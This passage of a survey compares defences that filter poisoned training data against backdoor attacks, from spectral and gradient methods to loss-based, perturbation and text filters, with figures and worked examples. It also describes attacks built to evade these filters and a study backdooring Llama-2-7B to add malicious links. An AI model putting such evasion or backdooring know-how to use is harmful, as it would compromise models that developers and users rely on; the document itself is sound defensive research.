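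The detection rate is 100%, the false positive rate is 7.0% (700 of 9,950), and precision is 6.7% (50 of 750). Almost all of the clean samples removed come from classes that contain no poison. If only 40 of the 50 poisoned samples rank high enough to be removed, the filter removes 710 clean samples and leaves ten poisoned ones.

Overestimating the number of poisoned samples discards too much clean data, and underestimating it leaves poison in the dataset. If the defender assumes 100 poisoned samples, the filter removes 1,450 clean ones, 14.6% of the total. If the defender assumes 20, it removes only 30 samples from each class, so at least 20 poisoned samples survive even with a perfect ranking. If the defender assumes 50 but the dataset has no poison, the filter removes 750 clean samples, and the choice of threshold has to allow for this loss.

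### SPECTRE and Beatrix

Spectral signatures can pick out the wrong direction. Suppose the landscapes also vary in brightness, with a variance of 100 along the brightness direction. The direction towards the poison has a total variance of only 7.84, so v points along brightness and the filter removes the darkest or brightest photos.

SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Brightness then has a variance of about 1, while the direction towards the poison still has a variance of 7.84 and stands out. The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates their covariance with a robust method that a small share of outliers can distort only slightly.

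The robust estimate is essential because whitening with the covariance of all the samples, including the poisoned ones, would also reduce the 7.84 to 1 and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which builds its defence around SPECTRE, constructs cases in which filtering without whitening, or with whitening based on an ordinary covariance, doesn't reduce the share of poisoned samples and can even increase it.

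SPECTRE then scores the whitened samples by a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

τᵢ = (xᵢ − m)ᵀ U (xᵢ − m)

Here xᵢ is a sample's whitened activations, m is the mean of these activations across samples, and the matrix U gives more weight to directions with unusually high variance. If U put all its weight on a single direction, the score would be the spectral-signature score. Spreading the weight helps when the outliers differ from one another, such as when one attacker uses a yellow square and another uses a red dot.

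SPECTRE's inventors reported nearly perfect results against standard attacks, according to Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. However, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE couldn't separate the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, even when it searched only the target class. The paper attacked dataset distillation, a method that compresses a large training set into a few synthetic samples.

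*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) proposes a different statistic, the Gram matrix, which holds the products of pairs of activations. It can reveal differences that don't show up in averages. Suppose two neurons each fire on half of the samples in both groups, but never together in clean samples and always together in poisoned ones. Each neuron's average is then the same in both groups, but the product of their activations is zero for every clean sample and positive for half of the poisoned ones.

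### Source-specific triggers and SCAn

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can make poisoned and clean activations overlap only by planting samples. The attack combines cover samples with a source-specific trigger, like the yellow square that works only on documents.

On a dataset of German traffic signs, the attack used 2% mislabelled pictures and only 0.1% cover pictures. The trigger then worked on 97% of signs from the chosen class and 12.1% of the others. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned samples mixed with the clean ones.

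SCAn, the defence in the same paper, compares classes with one another. It treats the activations r of a sample in class t as a sum:

r = μₜ + e

The identity μₜ is the same for the whole class, and the variation e covers things like lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates the covariance S of e from a small set of clean samples, and uses S to judge whether each class looks like one group or two:

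1. Divide the class into two groups at random and estimate their centres, μ₁ and μ₂.
2. Find the direction that best separates the groups, S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and reassign each sample according to which side it falls on.
3. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Calculate how much better two centres fit the class than one:

Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

where μⱼ is the centre of the sample's own group. For a toy case, let each sample have one activation and let S = 1. A class with activations −1, 1, 5 and 7 has its mean at 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 40. With centres at 0 and 6 they add up to 4, so J = 36. A class with activations −1, −1, 1 and 1 gives J = 4.

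Even clean classes fit two centres a little better than one, so SCAn looks for a class whose J is unusual:

J* = |Jₜ − median of J| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the classes' J values from their median. SCAn flags a class as poisoned if J* exceeds e² (about 7.39). If the median is 4 and the MAD is 1.5, the first toy class has J* = 14.4.

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on well over a thousand backdoored models. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method wrongly reported when it caught 95% of the poisoned classes:

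| | Traffic signs, ordinary trigger | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

These figures count classes, but in another test SCAn judged pictures one at a time as the model received them. When it detected 95% of attack pictures with source-specific triggers, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean traffic signs and 0.47% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers estimate that it needs to see about 50 attack pictures before it becomes reliable.

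For the traffic signs, SCAn needed a clean set only about 0.3% of the size of the whole dataset, and it still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean pictures in each class were poisoned. An attacker can target several classes at once to raise the median. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss some of the targeted classes at eight triggers. Tang and colleagues then made 10,000 attempts to find a trigger that would evade SCAn, using a month of computing, and all failed.

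The assumption about variation suits traffic signs and faces, which change with light and angle in much the same way whatever the class. It suits photo albums less well, because receipts vary in crumpling and print, while landscapes vary in weather and season. An album that mixes beaches with mountains might look like two groups even without an attack. A median taken over only four albums is also very unreliable. Developers of a photo app would have to test SCAn on the app's own clean data before relying on its results.

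### Attacks that hide the difference

An attacker who controls training can remove the difference directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a classifier together with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the activations whether a sample is poisoned. The classifier minimises

classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

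The model's score improves when it labels samples as the attacker wants and when the discriminator performs badly. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of the training data and tested two types of network on two datasets. With ordinary backdoor training, spectral signatures found between 97.6% and 99.4% of the poisoned samples. With the discriminator, the detection rate fell to between 31% and 53%:

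| Network and data | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, with discriminator | Attack success after filtering, ordinary training | Attack success after filtering, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 1.1% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% | 54.4% | 0.3% | 90.3% |

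Activation clustering also failed. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well it separated poisoned samples from clean ones. The index fell from at least 0.979 to between 0.0006 and 0.642. Even when they always removed the cluster with more poison, the backdoor still worked 74.3% to 96.2% of the time after retraining.

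Tan and Shokri's attack works only if the defender takes activations from a model the attacker trained. Tran and colleagues' algorithm would defeat it because the defender trains a freshly initialised model. An attacker who only sends pictures to phones or uploads samples to an enclave can't use the attack either. The danger is greater for a company that filters data using activations from a finished model it got elsewhere.

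Attackers can also evade the filter with planted samples alone. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), whose poisoned pictures look like ordinary members of the target class, tested spectral signatures on its own attack. The test gave the filter the correct class and let it flag 135 pictures, more than the 100 that were poisoned. The filter found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for the pair where it did best.

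In 2023 Qi and colleagues published an adaptive poisoning attack designed to make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones by the model's internal features. It combines cover samples with a trigger that is weaker in the training data than when the attacker later uses it, so the model learns a less dominant link between trigger and label. Like Tang's attack, it doesn't require control of training, so it is more relevant to data collected from phones than attacks that do.

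Separation can also be weak without any such effort. Qi and colleagues point out that it weakens when there are few poisoned samples and varies between datasets. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features don't separate well. But Tran and colleagues' tests, which were mostly successful, included single-pixel triggers, so trigger size can't be the whole explanation.

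### Replies to these attacks

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should use their control over training to create a difference between clean and poisoned samples, rather than wait for one to appear. Their confusion training mixes the suspect data with a small set of clean samples that carry random labels, and gives the random labels much more weight. In the photo example, clean landscapes would carry labels such as "food" and "people", so the model couldn't learn what a landscape looks like. None of the relabelled photos has a yellow square, so the model still learns to link the square to "landscape". Samples whose labels the model can still predict are therefore suspect.

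The method needs 250 to 2,000 trusted samples for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The researchers tested it on 14 attacks and four datasets, including one of malware, and report that it outperformed 14 other defences. It belongs with filters based on how a model learns, because it no longer depends on where the activations lie.

Khaddaj and colleagues chose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as the improvement from one more example:

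s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average score on samples with the feature when the training data contain k others like them. A few more receipts with a yellow square make the model much surer that such receipts are landscapes, whereas a few more ordinary landscapes change little. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a filter would have no reason to prefer the attacker's. But a defender may have such a reason. A strong natural feature can be useful, and removing its examples would damage the model for honest users.

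To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of it, and measured how much each training sample influenced the score on every other. They then searched for groups of samples that strongly supported one another and removed the 10% that turned up in such groups most often (20% in one case). The table gives accuracy on pictures with the trigger, so higher is better, and a model without a backdoor would score about 85%:

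| Attack and poisoning rate | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, first version | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5%, first version | 12.9% | 12.9% | not reported | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, second version | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5%, second version | 10.7% | 10.8% | not reported | 13.3% | 83.7% |
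| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures had almost no effect here against the attacks with 5% wrong labels, although they had nearly perfect results in other studies. Both filters worked in Tan and Shokri's baseline, which used the same dataset and poisoning rate. The trigger, the network and the number of samples removed may all have contributed to the difference. A published detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a filter will work in a new app, even when the attack appears to be the same.

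The strongest-feature method failed on the second row's attack when each subset held half the data. Those subsets already contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The researchers had to repeat the training with subsets of 30%. The method also needs far too much computing for a phone, and too much for most servers if the model is large. In the same comparison, a filter based on training behaviour needed much less computing and scored higher than the strongest-feature method against six of the eight attacks.

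## Finding poisoned samples by how they are learned and how predictions react

An attacker can make poisoned and clean photos look alike in a model's internal features, but the backdoor works only if the model links the trigger to the target label. A filter can measure other effects of that link. The model may learn poisoned photos faster or slower than clean ones, or keep giving them the same label when the defender distorts them. In most attacks, a poisoned photo's label also doesn't match what the photo shows.

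### Loss that falls too early

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method of Li, Koren and colleagues, relies on the model learning a strong trigger within the first few passes through the data. The defender trains briefly, ranks the samples by loss and sets aside those with the lowest. Easy clean samples would soon reach a low loss too, so the method replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

While a sample's loss is above the limit γ, training lowers it as usual. Below γ, the sign flips and training raises the loss. With γ = 0.5, the loss on most clean photos hovers around 0.5, while the loss on photos with a strong trigger drops so fast that it ends up well below the limit.

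The method needs no trusted clean data, but the defender has to decide how many samples to set aside. Li, Koren and colleagues set aside only about 1% and used them to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Unlearning doesn't require finding every poisoned sample, whereas a filter that cleans a dataset for later use has to find nearly all of them.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested the method as such a filter on CIFAR-10. Judging by the reported figures, the filter removed the 5,000 pictures with the lowest loss. Most of the attacks also used 5,000 poisoned pictures, a number that a real defender wouldn't know. The filter caught about 90% of the poisoned pictures when the trigger was a patch, but even with that advantage it caught almost none when the trigger differed from picture to picture.

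Gao, Peng and colleagues showed in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) that poisoned samples can also have a higher loss than clean ones. They often did with a source-specific trigger, and always did with Narcissus, the clean-label attack that uses a pattern the model already associates with the target class. Against Narcissus, a filter that removes the samples with the lowest loss would remove clean pictures and keep the poisoned ones.

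### Training a model to expose the trigger

Confusion training, the method of Qi and colleagues, uses trusted photos with wrong labels to spoil everything the model has learned except the trigger:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data.
2. Continue training on batches of suspect photos together with batches of trusted photos. Give each trusted photo a random wrong label, and draw a new one at every step.
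3. Discard the suspect photos with the highest loss from the training set and repeat step 2 on the rest, so that the share of poison rises with each round.
4. Go back to the full dataset and remove every sample whose label the final model still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

[ℓ(suspect photos) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(trusted photos with wrong labels)] / λ

With λ = 20, for instance, the wrong labels carry 95% of the weight. The labels have to keep changing because a network could memorise fixed ones. They also have to be wrong every time, because a model that guessed at random among four albums would still match the labels of a quarter of the clean photos, and the filter would remove those photos. Training on wrong labels pushes the share of matches below chance. To lose fewer clean photos, the researchers first look for classes that seem to contain two groups and filter only those classes.

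With 2,000 trusted pictures, the filter found between 96% and 100% of the poison in 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly removed at most 3.5% of the clean pictures. With 250 trusted pictures, it wrongly removed up to 21% of them, and 12.5% when the dataset contained no poison. Models retrained on the remaining pictures still reached almost 92% accuracy, compared with about 94% without a filter. Confusion training was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121.

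Qi and colleagues looked for attacks that would be harder to separate from the clean task. In one, the trigger made the model label a picture as the class after the correct one, so the model had to recognise the picture before it could apply the backdoor. The detection rate fell to 86.6% for this attack, and it was 83.6% for another in which the trigger was a rotation of the whole picture. In both cases the backdoor worked less than 8% of the time after retraining.

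Confusion training worked far less well against Narcissus. In Gao and colleagues' test, the attack poisoned 25 pictures, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, and confusion training found 12% of them. The likely reason is that the Narcissus pattern resembles real features of the target class, so wrong labels that make the model forget those features also make it forget the trigger.

ASSET, another method from 2023, trains a model in two opposing steps, lowering the loss on trusted clean samples and raising it on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples, but nothing offsets the rise for poisoned ones, so a high loss marks a sample as suspect.

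ASSET found 90.7% of the poisoned pictures in the Narcissus attack and wrongly removed 1.5% of the clean ones. It found only 73.4% in an attack with a source-specific trigger and wrongly removed 37.5% of the clean pictures. It also removed 37% of a dataset that contained no poison. Most datasets that a phone company trains on will be clean or nearly so, and a filter with that error rate would discard more than a third of its users' photos unnecessarily. Yuan and colleagues measured an average detection rate of only 20% for ASSET on CIFAR-10, but they warn that their choice of network may have lowered the rate.

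### The direction of the gradient

Yuan and colleagues' own filter starts with a model trained on the suspect data. For each photo, the defender calculates how much the score for its label would change if each activation in a layer increased slightly. These numbers form a vector called the activation gradient. A real landscape and a receipt with a yellow square are very different pictures, but the network learns to label both "landscape". Their gradients can therefore point in different directions even when their activations overlap.

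The filter compares these directions within each class:

1. Measure the angle θ₀ between each sample's direction and that of a trusted clean photo from the class.
2. Find the sample with the largest θ₀, and measure the angle θ₁ between every sample's direction and that one.
3. Calculate the spread of the class, √(average of (cos θ₀ − cos θ₁)²), and flag classes with an unusually large spread.
4. In a flagged class, score each sample by its closeness to the trusted photo, (1 − cos θ₁) / [(1 − cos θ₁) + (1 − cos θ₀)]. Remove samples that score below 0.05, and repeat.

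If a landscape's direction lies 10° from the trusted photo's and 110° from the farthest sample's, its closeness is 0.99. A receipt whose direction lies 115° from the trusted photo's and 5° from the farthest sample's has a closeness of 0.003, so the filter removes it.

Step 3 flags classes by comparing them with the median, as SCAn does, and this comparison is unreliable for an app with four albums. Yuan and colleagues add a fixed limit of 0.3 on the spread to handle attacks that target every class, which leave no clean class for comparison. A photo app might need such a limit too, but its developers would have to set it using their own data.

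The filter found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned pictures across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly removed 0.17% of the clean ones. It used ten trusted pictures per class, far fewer than confusion training's 2,000, and even one per class kept the detection rate above 90% for many attacks. However, it has to search every layer for the one that separates the samples best, which the researchers acknowledge could take a lot of computation for large models.

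The filter did worse than its average against the simplest attack, which adds a patch to pictures. It found 90.1% of the 5,000 poisoned pictures, leaving almost 500, far more than the 75 or so that Turner and colleagues needed. In tests with fewer poisoned pictures, the filter still found around 90% of them in most attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. That rate amounts to 250 poisoned pictures, ten times as many as Narcissus needs.

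### The spectrum of the loss

Telltale, the filter that Gao and colleagues proposed, uses the loss late in training. By then most samples have a low loss, but it keeps moving up and down from one pass through the data to the next, and poisoned and clean samples move differently. The filter works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and record every sample's loss after each pass.
2. Keep only the losses from after the model's loss on separate validation data has levelled off.
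3. Compress each sample's series of losses with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits the compressed series into slow and fast fluctuations.
5. Group the samples by density and remove the outliers.

A Fourier transform can distinguish between series of losses that have the same average. For example, one sample might have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and another a loss of 0.2 every time. The slowest component of the transform is the sum of the losses, which is 0.8 for both samples. The fastest component, calculated by alternately adding and subtracting the losses, is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 for the first sample and 0 for the second.

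Step 5 uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that can return a single group. K-means, tested as an alternative, labelled 51% of the samples in clean data as poisoned.

Telltale needs no trusted clean samples and no estimate of the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 it found 97.2% to 99.9% of the poisoned samples in four attacks with wrong labels, and 97.4% with a source-specific trigger. It also worked when the trigger was a coughing sound mixed into voice commands (97.3%) or a misspelled word in film reviews (99.4%), and on a model that estimates age from a photo (100%). Filters that compare classes don't work on the age model because it outputs a number.

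The paper's abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate, but some of the paper's experiments had worse results. The detection rate was 94.65% on spoken digits, and the filter wrongly removed 1.24% of a clean dataset and 1.97% of the clean pictures in one attack. These figures are still good, but a defender who plans to lose 0.61% of the clean data could lose three times as much.

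Against Narcissus, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned pictures (96%), while confusion training had found about three. Telltale also removed about 305 clean pictures, a false positive rate of 0.61%, so its precision was only 7%. Many of these clean pictures were probably unusual. In two other tests, Gao and colleagues found that the model had misclassified 59% of the clean pictures Telltale removed.

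The researchers also examined the poisoned pictures that the method had missed. The model gave about 60% of them a label other than the target, and the researchers conclude that the missed pictures have no backdoor effect. This doesn't follow for the roughly 40% that did get the target label, and the paper doesn't report the attack success rate after retraining.

The main drawback is the long training run on a fixed set of samples. Most of the CIFAR-10 models needed 120 passes through the data, and the Narcissus model needed 400. The defender has to see each sample's loss on many passes, which is impossible if phones join and leave between rounds and the samples stay on the phones.

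Telltale's hardest test was the adaptive poisoning attack that Qi and colleagues designed against feature-based filters. Telltale found 95.3% of the poisoned samples, compared with 93.5% for confusion training and 65.3% for ASSET. But the attack isn't designed to imitate the losses of clean samples, and Gao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows how Telltale works, so it is unknown how well Telltale would resist one.

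### Predictions that don't move

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. STRIP, a filter from 2019, tests for this by overlaying a suspect photo on many clean ones and having the model classify each mixture. A receipt mixed in turn with a beach, a face and a plate of pasta should produce varying and uncertain predictions. If the receipt carries a yellow square that survives the mixing, the model will label almost every mixture "landscape".

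STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy. For N mixtures and C labels, where pₙ,ᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for mixture n,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙ,ᵢ log₂ pₙ,ᵢ

If the model typically gives the four albums probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85 bits. With 0.97 for "landscape" and 0.01 for each of the others, it is 0.24 bits. The defender calculates H for some clean photos, sets a limit that few of them fall below, and treats suspect photos below the limit as poisoned. The same test can check photos when the model is in use, but it requires N extra predictions per photo.

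Yuan and colleagues compared STRIP with Anti-Backdoor Learning and their own filter on CIFAR-10. The table gives detection rates:

| Attack | Anti-Backdoor Learning | STRIP | Activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.7% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Blended | 82.1% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Warped | 18.9% | 1.2% | 97.8% |
| Different trigger in each picture | 0.2% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Source-specific | 33.8% | 67.6% | 100% |
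| Adaptive | 0.1% | 14.7% | 89.3% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 90.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Average false positive rate, all 12 attacks | 7.1% | 10.7% | 0.2% |

STRIP fails when mixing destroys the trigger. Overlaying a second picture hides the slight bends of a warp, and it also hides faint blended triggers. When Qi and colleagues used much less poison, at the lowest rate at which each attack still worked, STRIP found only 14% of the blended samples. The adaptive attack weakens the link between trigger and label, so the trigger no longer dominates the mixture.

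The clean-label result in the table shows that STRIP doesn't depend on wrong labels. It tests for a trigger that overrides the rest of the picture, and the clean-label attack uses such a trigger too.

SCALE-UP, from 2023, replaces the mixing with a change in brightness. The defender multiplies all pixel values by several factors, cuts them off at the maximum of 255, and counts how often the model keeps its original answer:

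consistency = copies with the same label / all copies

A pure yellow pixel has the values 255, 255 and 0 for red, green and blue. Multiplying these values by five and capping them at 255 leaves the pixel unchanged but turns most of the receipt behind it white. The trigger is still there, so the model's prediction stays the same. SCALE-UP needs only the model's predicted labels, so a defender can use it on a model whose parameters are secret. But a photo of a snowfield might also keep its label, and a trigger made of subtle grey tones might not survive the scaling.

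The best-known successor for cleaning training data is *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024). It turns the consistency test into an optimisation problem that divides the dataset into poisoned and clean samples, so it needs neither trusted data nor a threshold set by hand. Both methods work only on images, a limit that Gao and colleagues point out for much of this group, because they rely on making the input brighter, which has no meaning for text.

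### Photos that contradict their labels

All these filters look for traces of the trigger. When an attack uses wrong labels, a defender can ignore the trigger and check whether a photo labelled "landscape" shows a landscape. This is hard to do for thousands of photos without a reliable model, and the one trained on the suspect data is unreliable because it has learned the wrong labels.

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes LABOR, which avoids this problem by grouping the photos without their labels. A yellow square can't link a receipt to "landscape" if training never uses that label, so the receipt should end up with the other receipts. There are as many groups as classes. A person looks at up to 20 samples from each group and names the group. The filter then removes every sample whose group name differs from the prediction of an ordinary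 classifier trained on the suspect data.

The person can name a group correctly even if it contains mistakes. If a share p of the group really belongs to one class and the person looks at n samples, the chance that most of them belong to that class is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With p = 80% and n = 15, this is 99.6%. Naming four albums would therefore take about 60 photos. The owner could do that on the phone, but nobody at the company could do it without seeing private pictures.

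Grouping mistakes matter much more once the filter starts removing samples. On CIFAR-10, the grouping was 82.5% accurate. LABOR removed 5,253 pictures when about 500 were poisoned, so at least 4,753 of those it removed were clean, nearly 10% of all the clean pictures. On a harder set of 100,000 pictures from 200 classes, it removed 28,579, of which at most 10,000 were poisoned.

The retrained CIFAR-10 model lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%. After Qi and colleagues used confusion training against a similar patch, their model's attack success rate was 0.8%. Luo and colleagues also tested sound, text and network traffic, where the rate fell to between 6% and 15%.

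A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, could replace both the grouping and the person. An app would show it each photo and ask whether the picture belongs in an album called "landscape". The model isn't trained on the suspect data, so the poison can't affect its answers. But the model must be trustworthy, and it can't judge labels that depend on the owner. A photo of a mountain restaurant may reasonably be under "food", "people" or "landscape". Checking every photo this way also takes far more computation than running a small classifier.

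No version of this check detects clean-label poisoning, because the picture with the planted pattern is correctly labeled as a landscape. LABOR groups it with other landscapes, and the classifier predicts the same label. Luo and colleagues therefore restrict LABOR to attacks with wrong labels and suggest combining it with a filter such as ASSET. The combination would also have ASSET's false positives on clean data.

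### Words that carry too much weight

Text has one advantage for a defender, which is that he can delete a word and see what changes. ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for words that don't fit their sentence. It uses a language model to calculate the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. For n words to which the language model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

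ONION deletes one word at a time and recalculates the sentence's perplexity. If deleting "cf" from "I loved cf this film" lowers the perplexity from 400 to 60 (invented numbers), ONION treats "cf" as a likely trigger and removes it.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to answer questions. They poisoned 10% of the samples with triggers that made the model add a malicious link to its answer. On one dataset, ONION lowered the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 84.6% to 5.9%, but on another only from 99.5% to 91.1%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, which deleting words one by one doesn't reveal, the attack still worked more than 92% of the time on all four datasets.

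ONION also reduced accuracy on the clean task, from 39.4% to 25.8% on the first dataset, perhaps because the unusual words it removes from a question are often the names the question is about.

A trigger can also be a word that fits perfectly. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained medical text classifiers in which "fever" pushed the diagnosis towards high blood pressure, and the invented app name "TikTalk" made people with a social media addiction appear healthy. Their filter, SCOUT, ignores how natural a word sounds and measures its effect on the label. It trains a small temporary model on the suspect data and calculates, for each word in each sample of the target class,

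influence = score for the target label with the word − score without it

It averages these values over all the samples that contain the word and flags words whose average is above a chosen percentile. The defender removes every sample of the target class that contains a flagged word, discards the temporary model and trains the final one. This adds 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run. Afane and colleagues report that SCOUT detected their new attacks while preserving accuracy on clean text.

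SCOUT needs the target class as an input, but a defender usually doesn't know it and would have to run the algorithm for each class. SCOUT also flags some words even in clean data, because its limit is a percentile. If 5,000 words are common enough to score and the limit is the 99th percentile, it flags 50 of them. In film reviews these would include words like "excellent", so the filter would remove the clearest favourable reviews. A writing style used as a trigger should also be harder for SCOUT to find, since the style's effect is spread over many words.

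GradSentry, a filter proposed by Zhao and colleagues, examines whole samples rather than single words. For each sample, it calculates the gradient of the loss for the layer that turns the language model's internal features into words. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly it acts along different directions. The researchers expect a clean sample to reinforce what the model has already learned, mostly along a few directions. A poisoned sample also trains the model to link the trigger to a new output, which should spread the gradient over more directions.

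They take the 16 largest singular values, divide each by their sum to get the shares pⱼ, and calculate a normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. For example, with four values instead of 16 (and ln 4 in the formula), shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.42, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. The defender plots the distribution of H over all samples and sets the limit at the valley between the two peaks. If there is no clear valley, as in a clean dataset, the limit defaults to 0.7.

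GradSentry works before fine-tuning starts, so the defender doesn't have to train a backdoored model first. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample for a 7-billion-parameter language model. It reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks, including the biblical-style attack.

It also found all the poisoned samples, but on one dataset, WebQA, its F1 score was only 70% to 73%. When 10% of the samples are poisoned, an F1 of 71.5% with perfect recall means it wrongly removed about 9% of the clean samples. GraCeFul, a competing filter that groups gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned samples on WebQA but had a higher F1 score. It also reduced the attack success rate to zero, so stopping the attack on that dataset didn't require finding every poisoned sample.

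The larger uncertainty is whether this works on subtler attacks. Every poisoned sample trained Llama to add the same conspicuous link, and this new output may be what spreads the gradient. An attacker who wants a keyboard to suggest a particular restaurant after "best pizza in town" only needs the model to rank one ordinary name above another, and a sample that does this might look no different from any other sentence.

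### Requirements, costs and failures

| Filter | Signal | Requirements | Cost | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss falls early | Estimate of how many samples to remove | Short training run | Warped, varying and adaptive triggers; Narcissus |
| Confusion training | Label stays predictable after confusion | 250 to 2,000 trusted samples | Ordinary training plus several confusion rounds | Narcissus; many false positives with few trusted samples |
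| ASSET | High loss after two opposing steps | Trusted samples | Training with two opposing steps | Source-specific triggers; clean datasets |
| Activation gradients | Unusual gradient direction | 1 to 10 trusted samples per class | Training, then gradients in every layer | Missed about 10% of patched samples |
| Telltale | Fluctuation of the loss late in training | Same samples throughout training | Long training run | Untested against an attacker who knows the method |
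| STRIP | Stable prediction in mixtures | Trained model, clean samples to mix in | Many predictions per sample | Warped, varying and adaptive triggers |
| SCALE-UP | Stable prediction when brightness changes | Trained model, images | A few predictions per sample | Doesn't apply to text |
| LABOR | Group and predicted label disagree | A person to name the groups | Two training runs, up to 20 inspections per group | Clean-label attacks; many false positives |
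| ONION | Word raises perplexity | Language model | One calculation per word | Writing styles |
| SCOUT | Word strongly affects the label | Target class, percentile | 19% to 32% of a fine-tuning run | Flags words even in clean data |
| GradSentry | Gradient spreads over many directions | Language model before fine-tuning | 20 to 50 ms per sample at 7 billion parameters | False positives; untested on subtle outputs |

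## Setting the threshold: poisoned samples caught against clean data lost

Most filters score each sample and remove those beyond a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more poisoned samples but also removes more clean ones. On real phones, a filter that looked excellent in an experiment can remove far too many clean samples for each poisoned one it catches, because the share of poison is likely to be much smaller.

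### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate runs on 10,000 photos, 100 of them poisoned. It catches 95 poisoned photos, misses 5 and removes 495 clean ones, so its precision is 16%.

Suppose a million phones hold 500 photos each, and on one phone in a thousand, 10% of the photos are poisoned. That makes 50,000 poisoned photos among 500 million, or 0.01%.

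| | 10,000 photos | 500 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned photos caught | 95 | 47,500 |
| Poisoned photos missed | 5 | 2,500 |
| Clean photos removed | 495 | 24,997,500 |
| Clean photos removed per poisoned photo caught | 5 | 526 |
| Precision | 16% | 0.19% |

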